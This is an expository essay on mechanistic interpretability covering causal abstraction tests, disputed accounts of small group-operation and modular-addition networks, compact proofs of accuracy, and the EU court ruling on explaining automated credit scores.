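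David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that this pairing covers only one run. The refused applicant's trace, which fitted a wrong story about the default, was also only one run. An automaton's rules also determine what would have happened from other states and with other inputs, and the rock has to match those results too. Chalmers then found even this requirement too weak, because an object with the right outputs and a complete record of its inputs can, with a little extra machinery, match any automaton with the same inputs and outputs. He therefore required the automaton's state to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the object.

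### Two accounts of a network that combines shuffles

Shuffling five cards twice has the same effect as one of the 120 possible single shuffles. In 2023, two research groups trained small networks of the same design to name that single shuffle for any pair of shuffles, and they came to different conclusions about how the networks do it.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Mathematicians can assign each shuffle $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and gives every candidate answer $c$ the score

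$$\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\bigr),$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $c$, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. Adding numbers on a circle is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. In the main network, scores from just two sets of matrices explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the outputs, and using only those scores cut the error by 70 per cent.

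Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, couldn't find any matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the "matrices" are single numbers. On their account, the neurons sort shuffles into groups called cosets. One neuron might check whether card 1 ends up in place 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some place and contributes that place's number. The second shuffle fills place 5 from some place and contributes the opposite of that place's number. If the two places are the same, the numbers cancel and card 1 ends up in place 5. A nonzero total rules this out. With neurons for all 25 combinations of card and place, the network can find the answer by elimination.

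This account also did well in tests. When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't fit the pattern, 126 of 128 networks lost no accuracy. If only the difference between zero and non-zero matters, as the account holds, the networks should improve when negative totals become positive instead of zero. With that change, the average loss fell from about 0.000002 to less than a trillionth. They also argued that most of the evidence for matrices fits cosets too, because counting the cosets that two shuffles share gives scores that correlate with the matrix scores.

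Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, examined the conflict using 100 newly trained networks. They concluded that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons combine. The matrices move a small, fixed set of points among themselves. In the main case, five evenly spaced points change places just as the cards do, and the network needs neurons for every pair of points. A neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions. The new account also explains why networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. The first set needs at least 25 neurons, compared with at least 100 for the second.

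The most persuasive evidence came from a different kind of test. Wu and colleagues turned each account into a program that had to prove a minimum accuracy for the network, preferably in less time than it takes to try all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. Their own account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, and its program took on average about a third of the time needed to try every pair. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the networks. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account couldn't describe, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Passing the interventions was therefore only weak evidence that an account was right, although failing them could have shown that it was wrong.

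This settled the dispute for about half the networks. For most of the rest, the new account provided no guarantee either, although every network had both of the properties that the earlier groups had noticed. Wu and colleagues add that a failed proof isn't strong evidence against an account, because the proof may have used needlessly cautious estimates. Where they did settle the dispute, the parameters contained the facts needed to settle it, and the two earlier accounts had seemed equally good because both were incomplete.

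### The Clock and the Pizza

The network that adds on a circle has led to a similar argument. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found two methods. The Clock adds angles, as in Nanda and colleagues' account. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. All the pairs that add up to 4 have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The method has trouble with opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum.

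This weakness makes it possible to tell the methods apart. For a candidate answer $c$, the scores from one circle are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The extra factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in a network whose attention heads gave every position equal weight. The Pizza formula then explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. A network with ordinary attention seemed to use the Clock. Both networks were perfectly accurate, so their answers alone would not have revealed the difference.

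This would be two networks with one reading each, which is less troubling than one network with two. But in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two methods. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained models and looked at each neuron's total before the neuron changes negative totals to zero. In the supposed Clock network, these totals formed the same flat disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network. They conclude that both networks run the same algorithm, and that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues' account is still correct about the circles, but its description of how the network combines them needs revising.

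*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also treats Clock and Pizza networks as versions of one procedure that differ in the details of their neurons. The number of algorithms therefore depends partly on how much detail must match for two networks to count as running the same one.

### Testing a reading by swapping values

Causal abstraction turns Chalmers's demand into something researchers can measure. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave the main definitions in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and others have since applied them to neural networks. A network implements an algorithm, in this sense, if changing a step inside the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. For the network that compares two files, the test goes like this:

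1. Write the proposed account as an algorithm with named steps. Here the steps are "Does at least one file show a missed payment?" and "Do both?" The files differ if the first answer is yes and the second is no.
2. State which part of the network holds each answer. Let $h_1$ above 0 mean yes to the first question, $h_2$ above 0 mean yes to the second, and $y$ above 0 mean that the files differ.
3. Run the network on two applicants, copy one part's value from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. Make the same swap in the algorithm.
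4. Compare the two results, then repeat with other pairs of applicants. The share of swaps on which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose the first applicant has no missed payments and the second has one in each file. Copying $h_1 = 2$ from the second run into the first gives $y = 2 - 2\cdot 0 = 2$, so the output is "differ". In the algorithm, the first answer changes to yes and the second stays no, so the output is also "differ". The account passes all 16 swaps of $h_1$ and all 16 of $h_2$.

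On the rival reading, $h_1$ records whether both files show a missed payment. If the second applicant has only one missed payment, the answer is no for both applicants, so the swap shouldn't change anything. But $h_1$ rises from 0 to 1 and $y$ rises with it, so the rival reading fails. Shagrir's device was ambiguous partly because nothing further depended on its output.

The number of accounts that pass also depends on how finely someone compares the outputs. The network never produces a 2 by itself. If a 2 counts as a different result from a 1, the "at least one" reading fails as well, and only the original account, in which $h_1$ counts the missed payments, still passes.

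In a larger network, one answer may be spread over many neurons, so there is no single value to copy. Researchers then use a reversible translation $\phi$ to describe a layer's activity in new coordinates, swap one or more of those coordinates, and translate back. Usually, a computer searches for the $\phi$ that produces the most matches.

### How many accounts pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested a great many accounts of a network and counted those that fit. They trained a network with two middle layers of three neurons to decide whether two yes-or-no inputs differ, the same task as comparing the two files. They then searched for accounts in both directions.

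Starting from the network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each gave every answer correctly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose outputs fitted the neuron's values. They found about 536 such readings per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in all. Starting from the algorithms, they tested only two candidates and found 159 ways of placing them in the network that passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm. Exchanging 0s and 1s does not inflate these numbers, because they counted readings that differ only in this way as one.

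The first total counts circuits that work in isolation, and the complete network may not rely on them. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed interventions on the network itself. When the middle layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four tasks. Méloux and colleagues had expected some reduction because a network that handles more tasks has less spare capacity.

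These networks are tiny, but in a larger one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in much bigger models, but think anyone who expects this should have to show why.

### When the translation does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves the most general result. If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under certain conditions every algorithm for a task passes the swapping test on every network that solves the task. The inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Each layer must keep enough information to tell all the inputs apart, and each possible output must be reachable from some pattern of activity in that layer. The network also needs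 enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. The theorem covers swaps between values that real inputs produce, which are the swaps researchers normally use.

The condition about information explains why the result holds. If a layer still contains the whole input, a complicated translation can compute any intermediate answer from it, then write back activity that produces the output the algorithm requires. The translation then carries out the algorithm, and the network supplies little more than storage. Chalmers's object with a complete record of its inputs has the same weakness.

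The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names. With a flexible enough translation, this algorithm matched language models with random parameters on every swap. Those models had learned no English, so they can't have been following a rule about who gives what to whom.

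The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that a computer can find it or that it will work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a learned translation on names that weren't in its training data, it mostly failed. In a different task, one algorithm matched the network only about half the time even with a flexible translation, probably because the translation still wasn't flexible enough.

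Even if we allow only simple translations, such as rotations, they can mislead, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows. In its first example, which is hypothetical, one direction in a language model's activity controls the next verb, with −1 giving "is" and 1 giving "are". Someone then adds a neuron that records the subject's gender, −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", but doesn't connect it to any later part of the model. The activity is now (−2, −1) for a sentence about a man and (2, −1) for one about a woman, and the model continues both with "is".

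If the translation treats the diagonal between the two directions as one coordinate, copying that coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 2 to both numbers. The activity becomes (0, 1), and the verb changes to "are". The model then appears to choose the verb by gender, although the gender neuron can't affect anything. Trained models have no such contrived neurons, but they do have directions that happen to separate inputs by gender or some other property. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, translations only slightly more flexible than rotations produced false features of this kind.

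*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be several valid translations between a given network and a given algorithm. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is located.

### Narrowing the readings down

Restricting the translation is still worthwhile. In the experiments with names, linear translations matched better roughly as the language model improved during training, while the most flexible ones matched almost perfectly from the start. But any restriction assumes something about how networks store information, and there is growing evidence that they don't store all of it linearly. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their preference for linear translations. Testing a translation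 on new names or new kinds of sentence seems a better safeguard than simplicity alone.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's own. This would exclude a circuit that gets the right answers by a route the network doesn't take. But the trace is perfectly faithful by this definition, because it consists of those values. An account in more useful terms, such as "both files show a missed payment", can match only after someone has decided which values count as yes. Requiring faithfulness therefore can't replace a restriction on how values are translated into such terms, because without one almost any account can be made to match.

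Choosing the shortest account doesn't always settle which reading to accept, because people measure shortness differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an account posits, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these can favour different accounts. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, simplicity never singled out one account. They also ask why one extra neuron should be enough to reject a completely different explanation. Wu and colleagues' proofs avoid some of this problem, because a short account counts only if it also guarantees something about the network.

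Perhaps several accounts can be true at once. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The two descriptions of neurons in the shuffling networks were also compatible, since many neurons fitted both. But two accounts that place the same step in different neurons can't both be true unless the network computes that step twice. Some networks do run several copies of a method in parallel, so researchers have to check each case.

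Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals depend only on the mapping, so the debt is the reason for the applicant's refusal under every account that reproduces it. The accounts imply different results if someone alters the network's inner parts. This difference matters to the applicant if the lender's letter also describes how the network reached the refusal, for example by saying that the debt lowered the score by switching off $h_1$.

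Of the four replies, only the demand for matching intermediate values can support such a statement, because the statement is about what happened inside the network on this run. It needs a translation that someone fixed in advance and tested on other applicants. A preference for short accounts can only help decide which true statement to print. Accepting several accounts is fine as long as they agree on how the network reached its conclusion about this applicant.

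The problem is harder for a regulator who has to decide whether a lender's model refused a woman because of her sex. A swapping test with a linear translation might suggest that it did, even if the model only contains a record of her sex that has no effect on the decision. If sex is an entry on the application, the regulator can change it, rerun the model and see whether the decision changes. But when the model infers sex from other entries, there is no single entry to change, so the regulator has to rely on an account of the model's inner parts.

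## Measuring what knowledge of roles adds

A regulator who has to rely on an account of a model's inner parts needs a way to tell how useful the account is. One way is to use it for a task, such as guaranteeing that the lender's credit network refuses everyone with a debt. Anyone can get this guarantee by running the network on the four possible applicants who have a debt. Someone who knows the roles of the two middle neurons can get it without running the network, because a debt switches off $h_1$, the only neuron that can raise the score, and $h_2$ can only lower it.

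This saves little work with four applicants. But if the network had 27 more yes-or-no inputs, all feeding into $h_2$, there would be about 537 million possible applicants with a debt, and the argument wouldn't get any longer. The idea behind compact proofs is that people who understand how a network works should be able to reach a guarantee with less calculation than people who can only run it.

### The largest of four numbers

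Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer with a single attention head, and no neurons like those in the credit network. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5 per cent of the 16.8 million possible lists. On average, the networks get 99.92 per cent of all lists right.

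One group of weights determines how much attention each number in the list gets. Another determines what a number adds to the output scores when it gets attention. A direct path also carries the last number to the output without using attention.

Larger numbers get more attention. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much as the next lower whole number, so in the list 12, 41, 10, 40 the 41 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and the 40 gets nearly all the rest. The network then copies what it attends to, because each number mainly raises its own output score. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only about one list in 7,000 contains nothing larger. The order of the list and the direct path make very little difference.

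### From roles to a guarantee

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program takes a network's parameters and returns a number, and the argument shows that this number never exceeds the network's accuracy. A wrong account of the roles therefore can't produce a false guarantee, though it can produce one too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

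| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the parts (brute force) | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
| The split into paths | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 | $2^{14}$ |
| More of the account of attention | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |

The brute-force proof runs every list, which takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy.

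The next proof relies on the fact that attention only mixes the contributions of the numbers in a list. If the network outputs 50 for every list that ends in 30 and contains only 50, 30 and 20, and does the same with 10 in place of 20, then it must also output 50 when both 20 and 10 are present, as in the list 20, 50, 10, 30. The program therefore needs to check only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, assuming the least favourable order. This takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the guarantee is still above 95 per cent.

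The shortest proof in the table also uses the finding that attention falls steeply as numbers get smaller. Instead of checking each number well below the largest, the program assumes that the list contains whichever of them would most harm the network's answer. The harm is usually small because small numbers get so little attention. If another number is too close to the largest, the program counts the list as an error. This is partly why the guarantee drops to 70 per cent, although the networks are almost always right.

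These proofs also remove the usual need to choose a replacement for an ablated part. They assume the worst possible value for everything the account leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation".

Some of the remaining guarantee also depends on knowing the roles. A program that finds the worst case for two parts separately may use a different largest number for each, though a real list has only one. Gross and colleagues knew which parts barely vary, so they could move the stable portion of one part into the other before looking for the worst case. Without this step, the program performs about as many operations but guarantees only 34.9 per cent.

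### What a proof leaves unexplained

The last column of the table counts the values that a proof must calculate because the account doesn't supply them. Brute force treats the network as a black box that gives 64 output scores for each of $64^4$ lists, which makes $64^5 = 2^{30}$ unexplained values. Splitting the network into paths leaves three tables of 64 by 64 numbers and two small ones for position, 12,800 values in all, or about $2^{14}$. Treating attention as a single scale of size reduces the count to about $2^{12}$, with a guarantee of 67.5 per cent.

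Brute force therefore gives the tightest guarantee, but its 16.8 million traces don't explain how the network finds the largest number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula for unification can't be used to distinguish these traces from the sentence that makes sense of them, but proof length can. The count also shows that understanding is still limited, since the shorter proofs leave open roughly as many values as the formal model contains, which is only 8,320 parameters, or about $2^{13}$.

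Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, those that used more of the account generally gave looser guarantees, mostly because a shorter account of an untidy network leaves more out. Among proofs of the same type, though, a more accurate account gave a tighter guarantee. For example, proofs that assume attention depends on a single scale of size did better on networks where that was more nearly true.

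The parameters already determine every one of these guarantees, so knowing the roles adds no new fact about the outputs, but it lets us establish the guarantees with fewer operations. The operation counts leave out the work of finding the roles and devising the proofs, which for a network this small surely took more effort than running it on every list.

The shortcut matters more for longer lists. With twenty numbers instead of four, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. The proof based on the split into paths took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4 per cent on average.

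### Why small errors add up

Suppose an account leaves out 100 small terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.1. A proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a total of 1.

Something similar happens in the attention calculation, which multiplies several matrices together. The product is very close to a single scale of size, with a main component about 620 times larger than the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the remainders combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Multiplying the matrices out would have given the actual error, but the proof was meant to avoid that work.

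They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a network may work partly because thousands of small effects happen not to reinforce one another, and no account of roles would capture that. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of the typical case instead of guarantees about the worst one.

### Addition and shuffling

For networks that add on a circle, Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step in *Modular addition without black-boxes* for networks of the Pizza type that add modulo 59.

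Let $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ be the angles of the two numbers and a candidate answer. A Pizza network starts from the midpoint of the two numbers, which has the angle $(\alpha+\beta)/2$ or lies directly opposite it, so the neurons have to double an angle. Each neuron has its own offset $\phi$ on the way in and almost exactly $2\phi$ on the way out, and the offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Apart from a factor that is the same for every neuron, adding up their contributions approximates the integral

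$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\left(0,\; \cos\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}+\phi\right)\right)\cos(\gamma+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma).$$

The right-hand side is largest for the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve.

This account makes it possible to calculate an upper limit on the error without trying every pair of numbers. A program needs only the widths and positions of the rectangles and a limit on how steep the curve can be. In the main network, the guaranteed limit on the error was 48 to 70 per cent of the average area, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. Yip and colleagues count any limit below 100 per cent as evidence for the account, though the gap between the limit and the actual error shows how much they still can't explain. In 100 of the 151 networks they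 trained, every neuron's main frequency was the same for its input and its output. In most of those 100, the neurons approximated the integral well.

In the paper's main Pizza network, the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in the final scores and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent, which complicates the distinction between the two. Each neuron also responds weakly at twice its main frequency, and this makes up for the Pizza's poor performance on numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

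Wu and colleagues used proofs of this kind to settle part of the dispute over the shuffling networks. Their program uses labels on the neurons to build an idealised network, which is symmetric enough to check with a single run. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised network's. The labels can't simply include the answer, because the program has to return a valid guarantee even if the labels are false.

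Wu and colleagues learned from failed proofs where their understanding was incomplete. When they inspected the networks for which their account gave no useful guarantee, they found that many departed from it in specific ways. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others a quantity that should have been constant varied from neuron to neuron.

### How far the method has scaled

People wrote each of these proofs by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) instead describes how to get a proof from a crosscoder, a replacement network that reconstructs many layers of a model from one shared list of features. In principle, the same procedure would work for any model with a crosscoder.

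The proof goes through the model layer by layer. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the largest possible gap between the model's activity at layer $l$ and the crosscoder's version of it. Then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference and $\delta_l$ is the error that arises at that layer. If every layer could double a difference, a gap of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers, even with no new errors on the way.

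New error arises partly because several features often affect the same neuron, while the simplest version of the proof counts only the strongest. In a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for 30 per cent of the features' combined effect on an average neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. In a test on one middle layer, the experimenters kept only the strongest feature at each neuron. The ordinary crosscoder retained 10 per cent of the performance that its full list of features recovered, and one retrained to avoid overlaps retained 63 per cent.

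Even so, the method gives a useful guarantee only within a single layer of neurons, not for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff worked with models of up to about two billion parameters, but they too had to treat each layer separately, because solvers can't yet trace a set of reworded sentences through an entire model. However, the sparse autoencoder they retrained to be more faithful to GPT-2 also used 81 per cent fewer features at a time, so a shorter description isn't always less faithful.

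The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, studies much smaller networks and seeks a much fuller understanding of them. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For ARC, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy from its structure instead of from a sample of runs, without requiring a worst-case guarantee.

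The estimate works very well for a network with 10 parameters that reads two numbers. By comparing a few of its weights, researchers calculated that the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 tries, very close to its measured error rate. ARC also adds up how surprising the facts used in an explanation would be if they had arisen by chance. Here, 14 yes-or-no facts about the parameters count for 14 bits, four comparisons for 4 bits, and two near-equalities for about 22 bits, for a total of about 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into training it, and thinks this network plausibly meets that standard.

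The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It has not yet reached that level of understanding for one with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers. Researchers worked out that five of this network's 16 neurons keep track of the largest number seen so far, in some cases leaving out one of the recent ones. Using the same idea, they built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. But these findings aren't enough to explain the trained network's success. The researchers couldn't match most of its neurons to those in the handmade one, and they still can't estimate its accuracy from its structure as well as they could by sampling.

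Proofs of accuracy also need an exact statement of the right answer. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but nobody has defined a good chatbot reply that precisely. A more limited property, such as never refusing an applicant because of an earlier default, would be easier to state.

### Two routes to the same label

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a general definition of what these researchers are looking for. An interpretation, for them, is a pair of mappings into terms that people understand. One labels each part according to its place in the model's structure, and the other labels it according to what it computes. The two have to agree. If $m(p)$ is what part $p$ computes, then for every part

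$$I_S(p) = I_C(m(p)),$$

where $I_S$ gives the label based on structure and $I_C$ the label based on behaviour.

In the credit network, the earlier default feeds only into $h_2$, so someone might label that neuron "default". But with yes-or-no inputs, $h_2$ is above zero only when the applicant has both an earlier default and a debt, so a label based on its behaviour would be "default together with debt". At least one of these conflicting labels has to change.

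Gauderis and colleagues call the wiring of the network its "syntax" and the arithmetic that each part carries out its "semantics". Both belong to what Leslie calls a formal explanation. He uses "semantic" differently, for an explanation that is closer to the labels.

Many sets of labels can satisfy the definition, including useless ones such as "a mathematical function" for every part. Gauderis and colleagues therefore choose between accounts by description length, the number of bits needed to write something down:

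$$L(\text{model}) = L(\text{account}) + L(\text{model} \mid \text{account}).$$

The last term is the number of bits needed to correct the account's errors. For a lender's model with 30 yes-or-no inputs, a full table of decisions would need more than a billion bits. The rule "Approve people with a steady income and no debt" fits on one line, and if it were wrong about three applicants, listing them would take 30 bits each. Without the correction term, the shortest account would always score best, however wrong it was.

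For them, the best account is the shortest one that stays within an error limit chosen beforehand for each part, not simply the one that minimises the total. The limits apply to the parts as well as the final output, so an account that gets the right answers by a different route doesn't qualify. One can also rearrange a model into simpler parts without changing what it computes, as long as the extra wiring doesn't add more complexity than the rearrangement removes. They leave turning these ideas into automatic tools for later work.

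### When a short account explains nothing

Ayonrinde and Jaburi pointed out that a compressed file is short but explains nothing, so it is fair to ask why a shorter account should be considered better.

For compact proofs there is a fairly good answer, which is that the checking has to be short, not the text. A compressed file of the network's 16.8 million answers would be smaller than the original, but nobody could confirm that the answers were right without unpacking the file and running the network on every list. Knowing that larger numbers get more attention makes most of those runs unnecessary. Some steps of a short proof may still make no sense to a non-expert, because some of the savings come from matrix algebra and have no obvious meaning in terms of roles.

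Gauderis and colleagues accept the objection and add a second penalty to their score, for connecting the parts to ideas that people already have. Rearranging a model into simpler parts is an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to this penalty. The penalty depends on the person and is hard to measure, so they choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures that people find easier to understand. Compression then leads to more understandable accounts, but only because the code already ranks structures the way people do. Whether any code does that is an empirical question. When people had to predict a model's output from a list of weights or a decision tree, even which format worked better depended on the subject.

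ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers explanations that an algorithm would use and people would not need to understand. They could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Suppose a disaster happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to estimate the risk. An algorithm that could use the conditions' independence would need about three million runs.

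An explanation of this kind could simply state the risk without capturing anything general about the network. To prevent this, ARC requires the algorithm to do well on questions chosen at random after the explanation is finished. A regulator could use such a tool to check a lender's claim about how often its model makes a certain mistake. But the tool would not provide a semantic explanation in Leslie's sense, because nobody would have to understand what any part of the network does.

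## What courts and regulators accept as an explanation

In the European Union, people have a right to an explanation they can understand themselves. An explanation that only an algorithm can use won't help someone contest a refusal. The leading case on what the explanation must contain began with a phone contract that cost 10 euros a month.

### A good score and a refused contract

A mobile phone operator refused a contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria that she was not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The bureau went to court, arguing that anything beyond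 what it had already told her was protected as a trade secret.

It had told her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an unfavourable assessment.

Even if the remark about equal weighting was true, it explained very little. Suppose a bureau rates a person's age, sex and address out of 100 and averages the three ratings, so each has a weight of one-third. Someone with ratings of 90, 90 and 90 scores 90, and someone with ratings of 90, 50 and 10 scores 50. Neither person can work out the reason for their score from the weights, because the weights don't show how the bureau turns an address into a number.

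In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK still couldn't understand how the bureau had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the bureau gave her nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the bureau had done enough. She sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court then asked an expert what exactly the bureau owed her, and the expert listed four things:

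- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value the bureau had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different entries receive the same value

With these she could have recalculated her score, as anyone can with SCHUFA's published table. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores the bureau had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

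### What the Court of Justice decided

The Vienna court referred its questions about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to the Court of Justice, which answered on 27 February 2025. The GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The bureau owed this information even though the phone operator had refused the contract. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, explains that the Court had already ruled in a case about SCHUFA that a credit bureau's scoring can itself be an automated decision.

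"Meaningful" could mean easy to understand or worth knowing. The Court compared the regulation's language versions, found that they lean in different directions, and concluded that the meanings complement each other. It also looked at what the information is for. People have a right to contest such decisions, and they can hardly do so without knowing the reasons. Its main holdings ask for rather different things:

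| Paragraph | What the Court held | What this asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | People have a right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of its result | An account of the system and of the decision |
| 58 | The explanation must give the procedure and principles "actually applied" | An account that is true of this system |
| 59 | Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough | More than a formal explanation |
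| 61 | People must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and complexity is no excuse | The relevant inputs |
| 62 | For profiling like this, it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result | A counterfactual |

Paragraph 59 covers both forms of formal explanation, since the formula is the model and the description of every step is the trace. The Court objected that neither is concise and intelligible enough. It took no position on whether a derivation from the rules explains a result in the philosophers' sense, so Erasmus and colleagues could accept the ruling without changing their view. They would say that the bureau already has an explanation and must now give CK one she understands.

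The word "complex" matters too. SCHUFA's table is a formula, but a court might well accept it because people can look up their own points in a minute. It would probably reject a linear model with 5,050 terms, although each term is just as simple.

Paragraph 61 by itself requires fairly little. The lender's credit network uses income, debt and earlier defaults. If a letter listed all three, the refused applicant would know which data the lender had used, but not that only the debt mattered. The counterfactual in paragraph 62 would show them that.

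Paragraphs 58 and 62 are not fully consistent. A lookup table with the same outputs as the network would give the same counterfactual, so a counterfactual doesn't reveal the procedure that the lender actually applied. But the Court wrote only that the Vienna court "could" find a counterfactual sufficient, and its formal answer mentions just the procedure and principles. CDBF considers counterfactuals a good method. They may well become the usual one, because a company can compute them without understanding its own model.

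The judgment doesn't require a company to know what each part of a network does, so the Court asks for less than a full semantic explanation. The judgment also doesn't clearly require a reason for using a given input. The official guidelines it cites tell companies to find simple ways of giving the rationale for a decision "or the criteria relied on". A bureau could follow them by naming the address as a criterion, without telling the woman who moved across town why her address should count.

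### The case for handing over the formula

The Vienna court had a good argument for the expert's list. If the person concerned can't check an explanation, a company can give a false one, and the right to an explanation becomes worthless. The risk was real in CK's case, since the score she received contradicted the decision.

The refused applicant couldn't tell that a letter giving the earlier default as the reason was false, but anyone with the formula and the cut-off could. A counterfactual is easy to read but can be very expensive to test. An applicant told that clearing the debt would have changed the result can test this only by clearing it and applying again, and by then the lender may have changed its model.

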